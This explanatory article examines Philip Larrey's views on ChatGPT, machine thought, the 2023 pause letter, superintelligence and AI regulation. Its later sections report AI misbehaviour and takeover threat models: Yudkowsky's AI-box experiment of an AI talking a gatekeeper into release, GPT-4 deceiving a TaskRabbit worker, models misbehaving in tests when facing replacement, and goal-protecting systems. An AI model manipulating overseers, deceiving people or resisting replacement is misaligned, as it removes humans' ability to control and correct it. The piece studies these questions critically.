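# Philip Larrey on ChatGPT, generative AI and AI risk

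## Who Philip Larrey is and why he says chatbots do not think

Philip Larrey is an American Catholic priest and philosopher who teaches at Boston College and writes about artificial intelligence. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Catholic news outlets have often asked him to explain the technology, partly because he knows many of the executives who build it. He expects machines to outdo people at a great many intellectual tasks, but he denies that they think, understand or reason at all. He bases this view on Thomism, the philosophy that Thomas Aquinas built on Aristotle in the thirteenth century, which holds that a human being is a unity of soul and body.

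Larrey comes from Mountain View, California, and moved to Rome in 1984 to prepare for the priesthood. The Acton Institute's *Philip Larrey* lists him as a priest of the Diocese of Rome. His doctorate, which Larrey's *Curriculum Vitae* dates to 1994, was on the American logician W. V. O. Quine. He then spent two decades at the Pontifical Lateran University, where he taught logic and the theory of knowledge and became dean of philosophy in 2020. He began studying AI in the early 1990s while teaching a course on human thought. In July 2024 he told Thomas and Joseph, in *Interview with Vatican AI Expert and Author Fr. Philip Larrey*, that he had reasoned that studying how machines simulate human thought would make it easier to understand.

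Larrey's *Connected World* (2017) collects interviews with people in technology and business, including Eric Schmidt, then head of Google's parent company. *Artificial Humanity* (2019) applies the philosophy of Aristotle and Aquinas to AI. Larrey also chairs Humanity 2.0, a non-profit that works with the Vatican to remove obstacles to human flourishing. Flourishing, which means living well as a whole person, is his test for whether a use of AI is good. He moved to Boston in January 2024, according to Boston College's *The Catholic Church and AI* (2024). He sits on the advisory board of Magisterium AI, a chatbot that uses Church documents to answer questions.

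### How a chatbot produces an answer

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a list of numbers. Those numbers pass through many layers of arithmetic that use billions of adjustable values called weights. The last layer produces a probability for every token that could follow. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

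The weights are set by training rather than written by hand. The program predicts the next token of a real text, compares its prediction with the actual token, and shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers, on people's ratings and on problems with checkable solutions. Many newer models produce a long stretch of working before they answer.

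Larrey told Thomas and Joseph that a chatbot "simply is using statistics" to find the most likely meaning of a word and a fitting response. This fairly describes the output step, but not what the intermediate layers compute to get the prediction right. Much of the argument about machine thinking is about those computations.

Three more terms recur in his interviews. He uses artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean AI that can match humans at any task requiring intelligence. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, and Larrey expects it to follow AGI almost at once. The alignment problem is how to make advanced AI pursue goals that are good for people. In autumn 2024 he told Angelus, a Catholic magazine in Los Angeles, that the philosopher David Chalmers calls this the alignment problem, but the phrase comes more from AI researchers such as Stuart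 Russell. Chalmers's best-known coinage is the "hard problem" of consciousness.

A machine could meet the definition of superintelligence without being conscious, so Larrey can expect superintelligent machines and still deny that they think. In *Would super-human machine intelligence really be super-human?*, Larrey (2017) argued that machine intelligence will always differ in nature from human intelligence and will exceed it in significant ways. In the 2024 Angelus interview, he doubted that AIs have a will, or any wish to destroy humanity unless someone programs that wish into them, but he worried that more autonomous systems would come to look on people as inferior.

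### The argument from the soul

Aquinas, following Aristotle, holds that every living thing has two principles, matter and form. The form, called the soul, makes the matter into a living thing of a certain kind. Plants and animals have souls in this sense. The human soul has two further powers, intellect and will.

Larrey gave Thomas and Joseph a short version of his argument about chatbots, warning that he was leaving out many steps. He said that human language comes from the intellect, which is a power of the soul. When two people talk, one soul is therefore dealing with another through intellect, will and the senses. In his view, a machine has an operating system and algorithms but no soul, so its sentences don't come from an intellect, and it can simulate understanding very well without understanding anything.

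Larrey's argument depends mostly on the premise that no machine has a soul. He defended it at a DePaul University conference in the spring of 2026 (Gervasini, 2026, *DePaul University conference on Pope Leo draws conversation about AI, human dignity*). Aristotle thought that causing a human being took the sun, a divine body, as well as a man and a woman. Catholic theology replaces the sun with God. Larrey said that only God can create a human soul, so engineers cannot. He also credited Aristotle with the view that only human beings have an immortal soul, but that view is more securely attributed to Aquinas. Aristotle calls one part of the intellect deathless, and his readers have disputed ever since whether that part belongs to the individual.

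Larrey (2019) makes a parallel argument about the will in Religion & Liberty Online's *Artificial Intelligence*, where he summarises his book. He writes that a sufficiently complex AI can at best choose among options and can never decide, because deciding takes a will. He is more tentative elsewhere in the essay, writing that machines do not convey meaning "as of yet" and leaving open whether an advanced AI could become "ensouled". By the autumn of 2024 he was no longer tentative, and told Angelus that computers cannot reason "and they never will be able to". He also wanted a different vocabulary for what computers do. He suggested replacing "consciousness" with "self-understanding (artificial) agency", which is an odd choice because he denies that machines understand.

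Larrey told Thomas and Joseph about an engineer in San Francisco who hoped to upload minds to digital storage and asked him whether one could separate the soul from the body. Larrey answered that one can, "but that's called death." The engineer protested that nobody wanted to kill anyone. Larrey added that no technology would ever separate the two, and the engineer replied that people were working on it. Larrey's joke rests on the Thomist view that the soul is the form of a particular body, and so is not like a file that could run on other hardware.

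In the same interview, Larrey took up a harder question from Ray Kurzweil, the futurist and Google researcher, about whether there is still a difference if nobody can tell the machine from the person. Larrey said there always is, because the difference lies in what produces the words. In his 2017 chapter, he makes a similar point without mentioning souls, using a thought experiment by the American philosopher John Searle. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with rule-books that specify which characters to send out in reply to those that come in. Chinese speakers outside think he is fluent, but he understands none of the messages. Searle concluded that following formal rules does not amount to understanding, however good the replies. The standard objection is that the man is only a component, and that any understanding would belong to the whole system.

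### Can people tell the difference?

Larrey says the difference between people and chatbots lies in what causes their words, so no transcript could count against his view. But he also told Thomas and Joseph that he thought there would always be a difference "that the human being will be able to detect", a prediction that experiments can test. He qualified it by saying that detection was getting harder and that whether a machine could pass itself off as a soul was "an open question".

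Larrey's own experience had already suggested otherwise. In June 2023 he told the National Catholic Register's *‘Human-Centered AI’* that he had used ChatGPT to write a five-page essay on the soul in Aquinas, asking it for quotations and working with it to put the parts together. A professor of medieval philosophy gave the essay an A-minus. When told that a computer had written it, the professor said a computer could not have done that. The grade was for joint work, since Larrey had guided ChatGPT, but a specialist had not recognized ChatGPT's contribution.

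Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran a controlled test, reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Each judge held two text conversations at once for five minutes, one with a person and one with a program, and then had to say which was the person. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73 per cent of its trials when it was instructed to play a particular humanlike character. They picked Meta's Llama 3.1, given the same instruction, in 56 per cent. Without that instruction, the figures were 36 per cent for GPT-4.5 and 38 per cent for Llama. Judges picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, in 23 per cent of its trials.

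Guessing blindly, judges would have picked the machine 50 per cent of the time, but they picked the best version of GPT-4.5 over the real person far more often than that. Five minutes of small talk is a short test, and a patient expert might do better. The scores of models given no character to play also suggest that their default manner still gave them away. Even so, within a year Larrey's "always" was no longer true of ordinary people in casual conversation. He seems to have partly given up the claim before then. In the autumn of 2024 he cited to Angelus, without disagreeing, a headline saying that nobody could distinguish GPT-4 from a human being.

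### What "reasoning" means

In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that had been open since 1991. The company reported the result in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* and published the proof, along with a version in the proof-checking language Lean. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also made with AI, followed in November. If reasoning means reaching new, correct conclusions from premises by valid steps, then computers reason, and Larrey's "never" is false.

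Larrey told Angelus that reasoning is an intellectual process specific to human beings. By that definition, a machine's proof of a theorem is no more evidence of reasoning than a pocket calculator's sum, so such proofs don't refute his claim. They do show that accepting the claim doesn't help anyone predict which problems a machine will solve next. Most newspaper readers would take "computers can't reason" as a forecast of what AI will be able to do, and they would be misled.

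The Catholic moral theologian Camosy (2026), in *The massive opportunity hidden inside the AI revolution*, asks whether rationality is really humanity's defining characteristic, now that AI has begun to surpass human reasoning. In his 2019 essay, Larrey called the question of what makes people human easy and answered that it is rational intelligence and freely willed action. He can keep that answer only if he keeps the special sense of "rational".

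### The functionalist objection and the Thomist reply

Functionalists define a mental state by what causes it, how it affects other mental states and what behaviour it produces. The belief that it is raining, for example, is the state that seeing rain tends to cause and that, along with a wish to stay dry, makes someone reach for an umbrella. On this view, neurons can fill that role and so, in principle, can silicon. A functionalist will therefore say that Larrey has assumed what he set out to show. He observes that human language comes from an intellect belonging to a soul, and infers that nothing without a soul could have an intellect. This follows only if he also assumes that there is only one way to make an intellect.

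Thomists have an argument for that premise. In *Does AI Have a Soul?*, a lecture for the Thomistic Institute, Lazzari (2025) contends that AI lacks genuine abstraction and intentionality, and also lacks what an immaterial intelligence requires. Abstraction here means grasping a universal, such as the concept of a triangle. Any drawn triangle has particular angles and a particular size, but the concept covers all triangles, and Aquinas inferred that no bodily organ could hold such a concept. Intentionality means being about something. A Thomist will say that marks on a screen are about triangles only because people read them that way.

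James Ross gave a sharper modern version of this argument in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought* (1992). An adding machine's behaviour fits addition, but it fits equally well any number of other functions that agree with addition on every sum the machine will do before it wears out. No physical fact determines which of these functions it computes. Ross argued that a person who adds really is adding, so the person's thinking cannot be wholly physical. Functionalists answer that a brain is also a finite physical thing, and that a feeling of definitely adding proves little. The dispute depends on whether human thought is as determinate as Ross believed. If it is, simulation will never amount to thought. Otherwise, the contrast between people and machines loses its main philosophical support, and Larrey has to rely on theology.

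In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing, the British mathematician who proposed the test that Jones and Bergen ran, considered the objection that thinking belongs to the immortal soul. He replied that this seemed to limit the power of God, who could presumably give a soul to a machine if he saw fit. A Thomist can answer that a soul is the form of a living body, and a computer is an assembly of parts that is not alive. That answer depends on what computers are now, so it gives weaker support for the claim that no future machine will ever think.

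### Consciousness and Larrey's 2026 forecast

Larrey ties self-awareness to the immortal soul, so he rules out conscious machines for the same reason he rules out reasoning ones. He said at DePaul that animals are conscious, but only human beings know that they know. Pope Leo XIV similarly writes that AI systems "do not understand what they produce", in a passage of his 2026 encyclical quoted by the Catholic University of America.

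Larrey has contradicted himself on how conscious machines will *seem*. According to Gervasini's report, he said at the DePaul conference that people will probably attribute consciousness to machines that behave as if they had it, and that this grows more likely as the machines grow more sophisticated. About a month later, in Angelus' *Silicon Valley’s reaction to pope’s encyclical* (2026), he predicted that AI will seem less conscious and self-aware as it develops. He gave no reason, and added that this was at least his hope.

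The evidence favours what he said at DePaul. Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming surveyed 300 Americans for *Folk Psychological Attributions of Consciousness to Large Language Models* (2024), and about two thirds credited ChatGPT with at least some experience. People who used it more attributed more experience to it. What chatbots say about themselves is poor evidence either way, because developers can train a model to claim or deny consciousness. In 2024 Larrey imagined ChatGPT claiming to have emotions and to get hurt when people yell. According to the notes to a later podcast with him, We Over Me's *AI CEOs seek moral clarity from the Vatican*, ChatGPT says it is not conscious.

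Experiments on introspection try to get round this by checking a model's reports against its internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, recorded the pattern of internal activity for a concept, such as text in capital letters. He then added that pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated exchange and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and correctly named the concept about a fifth of the time, and it almost never reported an injected thought when there was none. The most capable models he tested did best. Lindsey called the ability unreliable and did not conclude that Claude is conscious.

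A sceptic could reply, as footnotes2plato argues in *Artificial Intelligence as Cognitive Enclosure*, that people have written about their inner lives for millennia, so a program trained on their writing will produce introspective sentences, and the evidence of introspection is in the training data. This explains where Claude gets the vocabulary better than it explains how a model can name a concept that appears nowhere in the conversation. Larrey could accept Lindsey's result and still call it simulation, but his June forecast is harder to defend because the more capable models in this experiment looked more self-aware.

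He made the forecast when asked about Christopher Olah, the Anthropic co-founder who helped present the encyclical. He then told Angelus that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, could not rule out that Claude is conscious and had "backtracked on eliminating a previous version" because doing so might offend the machine's dignity. Larrey thinks all this assumes that the machines are already in some sense self-aware.

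He is right about Amodei, who said in a *New York Times* interview in February 2026 that Anthropic does not know whether its models are conscious but is open to the possibility. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, which sets out how the model should behave and why, expresses similar uncertainty about its moral status. Neither Amodei nor the constitution assumes that Claude is conscious or has moral status. An essay from the Prindle Institute, an American ethics centre, describes the constitution as a bet that it is worth acting as if Claude can judge and reason morally, whether or not it can.

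Larrey is less accurate about the old models. In *Commitments on Model Deprecation and Preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released for as long as the company exists, and to interview each one before retiring it. Anthropic gave several reasons for this general policy. Some models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement, some users grow attached to a particular model, and researchers want to study old ones. It listed the models' possible welfare last and called that reason the most speculative. Larrey may have been thinking of Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired in January 2026 and then kept available to paying subscribers.

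## 2023: ChatGPT, the call for a pause and guardrails

Larrey gave one of his first interviews about ChatGPT in Rome on 21 March 2023, a week after OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4. America Magazine (2023) published the interview two days later. In Catholic News Service's *AI and the meaning of life* (2023), he spoke of "catastrophic risks" from unchecked use of AI, such as disinformation and computer code that hackers could use. He also worried that minors would ask chatbots for help in breaking the law, and that people would grow dependent on the software and stop thinking things out for themselves. "We become lazy," he said. These examples all involve people misusing a chatbot or relying on it too much, rather than a machine escaping human control.

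Larrey wanted parental controls and continued human involvement in decisions that draw on AI, such as legal ones. He also repeated Pope Francis's call for "person-centered AI". He did not think anyone could halt the technology, because the market motivation was too strong. "I don't think you can put the genie back in the bottle," he told Catholic News Service. That January, Microsoft had announced an investment in OpenAI that newspapers put at $10 billion.

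### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, dated its open letter 22 March, the day after Larrey's interview. The letter became news a week later, when Kahn (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories. The letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (Future of Life Institute, 2023), called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted a public and verifiable pause that included every key company, and a government moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, and outside experts would check compliance. The signatories also wanted new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research.

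The limit "more powerful than GPT-4" is vague. In its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute suggested using the amount of computation in a training run as a stand-in for power. It added that the pause would not affect other AI research or systems already on the market.

In July 2024 Larrey told Thomas and Joseph that the organisers had asked him to sign and that he did, giving his place on the list as "like 1,472." A blogger's copy of the names from March 2023, *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023), has "Philip Larrey, Humanity 2.0 Foundation, Chairman" at number 405. There is little reason to doubt that he signed, since the entry agrees with his own account, although a blog is a weak source and pranksters had added false names to the letter. The numbers may differ because the institute later reordered the list.

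Larrey credited the letter to the physicist Max Tegmark, who is president of the Future of Life Institute, and to the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin. The institute says its staff wrote the letter in consultation with AI researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the heads of several organisations. The other signatories first saw it when they were asked to sign it.

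He also wrongly told Thomas and Joseph that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, "originally signed it" and then pulled out. When Gorrell, a journalist at Pirate Wires, asked about Altman's name, Anthony Aguirre of the institute replied that Altman's and Bill Gates's signatures were fake and that the institute had removed them. Altman's name reappeared after the letter's public release. Fortune (2023) reported on 30 March that nobody from OpenAI had signed. Larrey may have seen Altman's name on an early version, noticed later that it was gone, and assumed that Altman had changed his mind.

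Altman did sign a different statement two months later, Meyer (2023) reported in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*. In a single sentence, the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, without requesting a pause. Two of Altman's fellow OpenAI co-founders, John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba, also signed.

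The National Catholic Register confused the March letter with the May warning when it introduced its interview with Larrey that summer. It said that the Future of Life Institute had released a second letter in May, and attributed to it a warning about laboratories "locked in an out-of-control race". Those words come from the March letter. The mistake obscures a disagreement, because Altman endorsed the May warning but complained that the March letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed.

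### Why sign, if nobody could stop it?

Within days of saying that the market would keep AI going, Larrey signed a letter asking for part of it to be halted. The two positions are closer than they look, because he had been talking about the technology as a whole, while the letter concerned the largest training runs at a handful of companies.

Market pressure was also one of the Future of Life Institute's reasons for wanting a joint pause. A company that stops alone loses ground to its rivals, so each may carry on even if all would rather slow down. The institute believed that the laboratories' leaders were in this position and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve the pressure. Someone who thinks no single company can resist the market therefore has a good reason to sign.

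Larrey did not give this reason when he described signing. In 2024 he told Angelus that the market motivation seemed "nearly impossible to overcome", and that he urges executives not to make money their only motive. His advice appeals to individual conscience, but an executive who follows it still faces the same competitors.

The laboratories did not pause. Google said in May 2023 that it was already training Gemini, its rival to GPT-4. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, announced a new AI company in July. Altman had said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so "for some time". OpenAI therefore did part of what the letter asked for a while, but made no commitment that outsiders could check. No government imposed a moratorium. The Decoder later concluded that the letter had sparked debate but had no impact on the industry's pace.

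Larrey's forecast therefore held up, though some of the letter's less noticed requests did advance. In October 2023, for example, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the US government. Some people had thought six months far too short, including the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who by Larrey's account refused to sign for that reason. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. That statement has drawn about 134,000 signatures, compared with about 32,000 for the pause letter.

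In May, Magni (2023), in *Intelligenza artificiale, fra paure infondate e veri rischi*, responded to the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google and was warning that machines might soon be more intelligent than people. Magni cited Larrey's 2019 argument that AI cannot really decide because it has no will, and inferred that AI could never equal or surpass human beings. Readers of the Italian Catholic press could therefore have thought that Larrey rejected the alarm about AI altogether. But Larrey does not draw Magni's conclusion, since he expects machines to outdo people at a great many intellectual tasks.

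### ChatGPT at the university

The Register interviewed Larrey by telephone in late June. One of his professors had told him to ban ChatGPT at the university, and he had refused. He reasoned that the students would use it anyway, so teachers should find out how it could improve their understanding. In March, he had similarly said that educators would have to change how they teach and what they test for.

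Larrey told the National Catholic Register that students who take credit for work that isn't theirs are cheating. But he did not count working with ChatGPT as plagiarism, because plagiarism means copying someone else's work and ChatGPT "is actually creating something new with the student". His condition was that students should disclose that they used it, as he said American judges have to when they use software in deciding a sentence.

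His evidence was the A-minus essay on Aquinas. Larrey called ChatGPT's first draft "a little bit superficial", but it improved once he asked for quotations from Question 84 of the *Summa Theologiae*, which concerns how the soul knows bodily things. He had studied Aquinas for most of his life, so he knew what the draft lacked and where the quotations belonged.

The essay fooled a specialist, which suggests that a ban would be hard to enforce. It is much weaker evidence that ChatGPT helps students learn. Larrey's judgement turned a superficial draft into a good one, and a beginner doesn't have that judgement yet. Chatbots in 2023 also often made up quotations. Larrey was well placed to catch a false one, but a first-year student might have copied it. His worry from March, that people would turn to the machine instead of thinking, applies far more to the student than to him. His policy could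 still work if teachers set tasks that make students do what he did, such as finding the weak points in a draft and checking its sources.

### Nuclear codes, ransomware and early release

By June, Larrey was also talking about loss of control. He said people would give AI more power over the digital world because it works better and faster, as they had already done with trading on Wall Street, and would then fear that they could not take that power back.

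Altman had told Larrey that his greatest concern was a "malevolent force" using OpenAI's technology. To explain this, Larrey asked what would happen if ChatGPT got the codes for an atomic weapon. He also cited the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, which supplies much of the fuel on the American East Coast. Hackers had used ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Larrey asked what would happen "when the software decides to do something like that on its own".

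The nuclear example is the weaker of the two. American launch codes prove that an order is genuine, but people still have to carry it out, so a chatbot that learned the codes could not fire a missile with them. A ransomware attack requires only software skills and a way into a network, and Larrey had already pointed out in March that chatbots could write code for hackers.

Larrey did not distinguish between two dangers here. Altman was worried about bad people using AI, whereas Larrey's pipeline question was about software that attacks without anyone telling it to. His word "decides" is also surprising, because he holds that no AI can decide anything. He was probably speaking loosely, and a company with locked computers has the same problem whether or not the program that locked them has a will.

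Larrey nevertheless thought that Altman had a point in wanting to "get ChatGPT out there". He told the National Catholic Register that Altman's argument was that people should start using the technology while the existential risks are very low, so that developers can work out how to deal with those risks before they grow. Meanwhile, Altman was setting up "guardrails", such as keeping ChatGPT off the dark web, the hidden part of the internet where people sell drugs and guns. Altman also suggested that the US government should require a licence to operate a large AI platform. Larrey remarked that these ideas came from Altman and not from the senators, who he thought did not really understand what was happening.

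Larrey left out an obvious drawback of licensing. A company as rich as OpenAI can afford lawyers and safety audits more easily than a new competitor can, so the rule might protect the firm whose chief executive proposed it. Larrey told Angelus in 2024 that some people criticise him for being too easy on Altman and other executives, and that he is careful because he doesn't want to alienate them. The criticism seems fair here, because he repeated Altman's case for early release approvingly without mentioning that Altman and OpenAI had a commercial interest in it.

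### Can early release and a pause go together?

The pause letter's signatories wanted developers to build powerful systems only once they were confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable. Larrey described Altman as hoping to gain that confidence by releasing systems and seeing what went wrong. Larrey backed both approaches within about three months. When The Register asked him which breakthroughs had led some people to call for a pause, he didn't mention that he was one of them.

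The two ideas are compatible if they apply to different systems. Under the Future of Life Institute's proposal, OpenAI could have kept ChatGPT on the market, studied how people misused it, and waited before training anything larger than GPT-4. Altman's argument works only while the risks are low, so it implies a stopping point. The institute already saw warning signs. In a test, GPT-4 had tricked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit into solving a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. In 2022, researchers had shown that a drug-design model could come up with new biochemical weapons.

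Licensing could connect the two approaches, since a regulator could refuse to permit a larger model until the developer had fixed the faults of the last one. The Future of Life Institute addressed licensing in October 2023 in a joint letter with the youth group Encode Justice, listed in its *FLI Open Letters*.

ChatGPT's success drew money and rivals into the industry, which strengthened the market pressure that Larrey thought nobody could resist. A company that releases a product early to learn about its risks may therefore make a later pause less likely.

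Larrey also made a factual mistake when he told the National Catholic Register that the algorithms were learning more as they interacted with about 300 million people, and that "the more you interact with it, the better it performs". ChatGPT does not learn continuously from its users. Its weights stay the same until OpenAI trains and releases a new version. A user can get better answers by adding detail, because the program processes the earlier messages of a conversation along with the latest one, but this changes nothing for anyone else. OpenAI can choose to train later models on saved conversations, but that is a separate step. The mistake matters because a pause in training would do little good if ChatGPT grew more capable simply through use by millions of people. Since it doesn't, a company can stop training larger models and leave the existing one available.

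## 2024 to early 2025: superintelligence, regulation and Pope Francis

By the summer of 2024 Larrey was talking more about what would happen once machines surpassed people. In July he told Thomas and Joseph that AGI would lead "immediately" to superintelligence, which he called "a game changer". Altman had said AGI was about ten years away, and Larrey thought Altman was in a position to know, since OpenAI would be among the first to build it. Larrey would not give a date himself, and said that anyone who claims to know what the next five years hold for AI is wrong.

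He gave no reason for "immediately" except that he agreed with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the researcher who had thought the pause letter too weak to sign. The usual argument comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, who pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual task. A machine that matched people at every such task could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. This makes rapid progress plausible, but the next machine may still need new chips and months of training. Abilities also develop unevenly. A program that proves theorems no mathematician could prove may be mediocre at other work, so AGI may not arrive on a single day.

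Larrey summarized Yudkowsky as claiming that AGI will kill every human being on earth. In *Time* in March 2023, Yudkowsky had called this the most likely result of building superhuman AI under anything like current circumstances. He argued that a very capable system pursuing almost any goal would have a use for the energy and materials that people need. Even if it didn't hate anyone, it would spare people only if its makers had given it a reason to, and Yudkowsky thinks nobody knows how to do that. Larrey left out the condition about current circumstances, which matters because the purpose of alignment research is to change them.

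"We should listen to him," Larrey said, but he tried to be "less apocalyptic". He expected people to learn to live with AIs, though he admitted he was not sure how. When people ask whether he is an optimist or a pessimist, he says he is hopeful, as he thinks a priest has to be.

### The AI box

Larrey also described Yudkowsky's "AI box" thought experiment, in which engineers build an AGI and keep it on a computer with no internet connection. It can communicate only with a gatekeeper, who can release it. Yudkowsky argues that a machine much more intelligent than the gatekeeper would find a way to persuade the gatekeeper to let it out. Larrey taught the idea with Alex Garland's film *Ex Machina*, in which a robot locked in a remote house manipulates a visitor into helping it escape.

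Yudkowsky ran the experiment with volunteers who were sure they would never open the box. He played the AI and they played the gatekeeper, typing to each other for at least two hours. Larrey told Thomas and Joseph that the challengers had "all lost", but in a 2008 essay, *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!*, Yudkowsky reported three wins and two losses. He has kept the conversations secret, so nobody else can judge how he won. Five games is a small sample, but if a human can sometimes talk his way out, a gatekeeper's resolve is a poor safeguard against a more persuasive AI.

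Companies gave chatbots to the public and then connected them to the internet instead of keeping them isolated, so an AI's goals matter more than whether it can escape.

### Rules, goals and human flourishing

Larrey doubts that rules can control advanced AI, because "the AI's will just change the rules." He had recently argued this in a debate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). His examples of rule-based ethics were the Ten Commandments, Immanuel Kant's moral philosophy and John Stuart Mill's utilitarianism. Utilitarianism is an odd choice because it is closer to a goal than to a list of rules. Utilitarians judge actions by how much happiness they produce, and in the simplest version they would break any other rule if that did more good.

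A system whose goal conflicts with a rule will treat the rule as an obstacle and look for a way round it. But it has a reason to protect the goal itself, because changing the goal would make it less likely to be achieved. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this point in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). It gives Larrey a stronger case for preferring goals to rules than the one he made, but a system would protect a bad goal just as firmly.

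Larrey wants AIs to be "dedicated to human flourishing, and therefore they won't destroy us." This restates the alignment problem without solving it, because someone still has to define flourishing. Thomists can help. Aquinas, for example, would not count people as flourishing just because machines kept them contented with flattery or drugs. But many people reject his account of human nature, and developers would have to choose between rival accounts.

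Developers would then have to make the system pursue that goal, including in situations that never came up in training. This is the harder part, because a system whose goal is flourishing and one that has only learned which answers its trainers approve of can behave identically during training. Larrey offered no method for distinguishing the two. In Inside the Vatican's *An interview with Fr. Philip Larrey, PhD*, also from the summer of 2024, he admitted that alignment is "not going to be easy", but he thought researchers were laying the groundwork for success.

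Larrey twice praised Elon Musk's remark that AI should find humanity an interesting part of the universe. He recalled Musk making it at MIT about four years earlier, though the best-known version comes from a Fox News interview in April 2023. Musk thinks a curious machine would want to keep people around. But a machine could preserve humanity as an object of study, as biologists keep mice in cages, while denying people nearly everything Larrey means by flourishing.

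### Is an AI takeover a misconception?

Larrey sounded much calmer a few months later, when he spoke to Angelus in the autumn of 2024, shortly before a Vatican conference in late October. Asked about ungrounded fears, he said the most popular misconception was that AIs would take over the world. He wanted to give people hope that they would not end up "crushed by Terminators". But he also said that a friend, an evolutionary biologist, "has a point". She had told him that people are at the top of the food chain because they are the most intelligent beings on the planet, and would come second to anything more intelligent.

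This fits what he said in July if he means a takeover is possible but unlikely, or that people wrongly expect one from today's chatbots. On either reading, his advice to be prudent rather than afraid makes sense, but "misconception" is the wrong word for a small chance of catastrophe. If he means a takeover will not happen, he can't also hold that Yudkowsky's warning is hard to dismiss.

Larrey's doubt that AIs have a will also does not answer Yudkowsky's argument, which depends only on a capable system having a badly chosen goal. Developers could give a system such a goal by accident. Larrey came close to admitting this when he added that many AIs "end up doing their own thing".

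### What Hassabis and Altman told him

Larrey told Angelus that he had asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he worried that the technology could "go off the rails". By Larrey's account, Hassabis replied that he had built in so many safeguards that nobody could misuse or manipulate it, and Altman told him that ChatGPT was "completely fenced in".

These are Larrey's recollections of private conversations, and the two men may have been talking only about their current products. Both had publicly signed the May 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

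The assurances were too strong even for the products of the time. In May 2024 the British government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) reported that basic tricks could defeat the safeguards of every model it had tested, though it did not name the models.

Such weaknesses matter more as models become more capable, because people who bypass the safeguards can do more harm. Keeping criminals out also doesn't stop a model from pursuing a bad goal on its own, which is the danger Yudkowsky has in mind.

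Responding to the complaint that he is too easy on executives, Larrey said that people should not demonise them, and that they would not visit Rome if the Church told them to sell their companies first. He said he had learned this approach from Pope Francis, who "doesn't wag his finger" at the executives Larrey brings to him but invites them to talk. In late April 2024 he told Religion News Service that Altman, Hassabis and Musk regularly visited the Vatican for private meetings with Francis. When a journalist in San Francisco told him that Altman was the problem, Larrey replied that Altman was "part of the solution".

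This is a good defence of talking to executives, but it doesn't justify passing their assurances on to magazine readers unchecked. Larrey told Inside the Vatican that the market motive is the driving force behind AI, and told Angelus that it was his greatest concern. If he is right, AI companies' executives have a strong reason to make their products sound safe.

At a Vatican forum that Larrey's foundation held in May 2024, Keyun Ruan, chief information security officer at Google's parent company, asked, "Why do we need AGI?" *Tech leaders discuss AI and well-being at Vatican conference* (McLellan, 2024) reports her complaint that investment in alignment, ethics and human flourishing was far below investment in AGI. Larrey repeated his flourishing test at the forum and warned that people tend to give AI more autonomy because it does its jobs well. Humanity 2.0 listed the AI company SingularityNET,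 whose chief operating officer spoke on a panel, among the forum's sponsors. Larrey's foundation depends in part on the industry he advises, though the sponsorship is not evidence that the company shaped what anyone said.

### The EU AI Act and systems built elsewhere

Larrey told Angelus that the European Union's AI Act was probably the best attempt at regulation so far. He thought it required companies to ensure that users know "exactly how the AI is operating", and he reported Altman's complaint that this would set innovation back several years. But the Act contains no such requirement, and no developer could meet one, because nobody can fully explain how a large language model reaches a particular answer.

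The actual duties are narrower. Companies must tell people when they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious, and must label deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video). Developers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, must give businesses that use these systems enough information to interpret the results. Developers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data.

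Larrey also suggested that the EU should have involved the people who build AI, but it did hear from them. *Time* reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken the draft and that some of its suggestions had made it into the text. Larrey was right that Europe would worry about falling behind. The Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. According to the National Law Review, an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The same amendment banned apps that make fake nude images of people, effective 2 December 2026.

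For the United States, Larrey preferred the approach of Senator Chuck Schumer, who had brought technology executives and legislators together in a closed meeting in 2023. Larrey said the executives understood AI and the legislators understood how to make laws, and he called this approach "the winning road". It led to a list of policy proposals in May 2024 but no general AI law.

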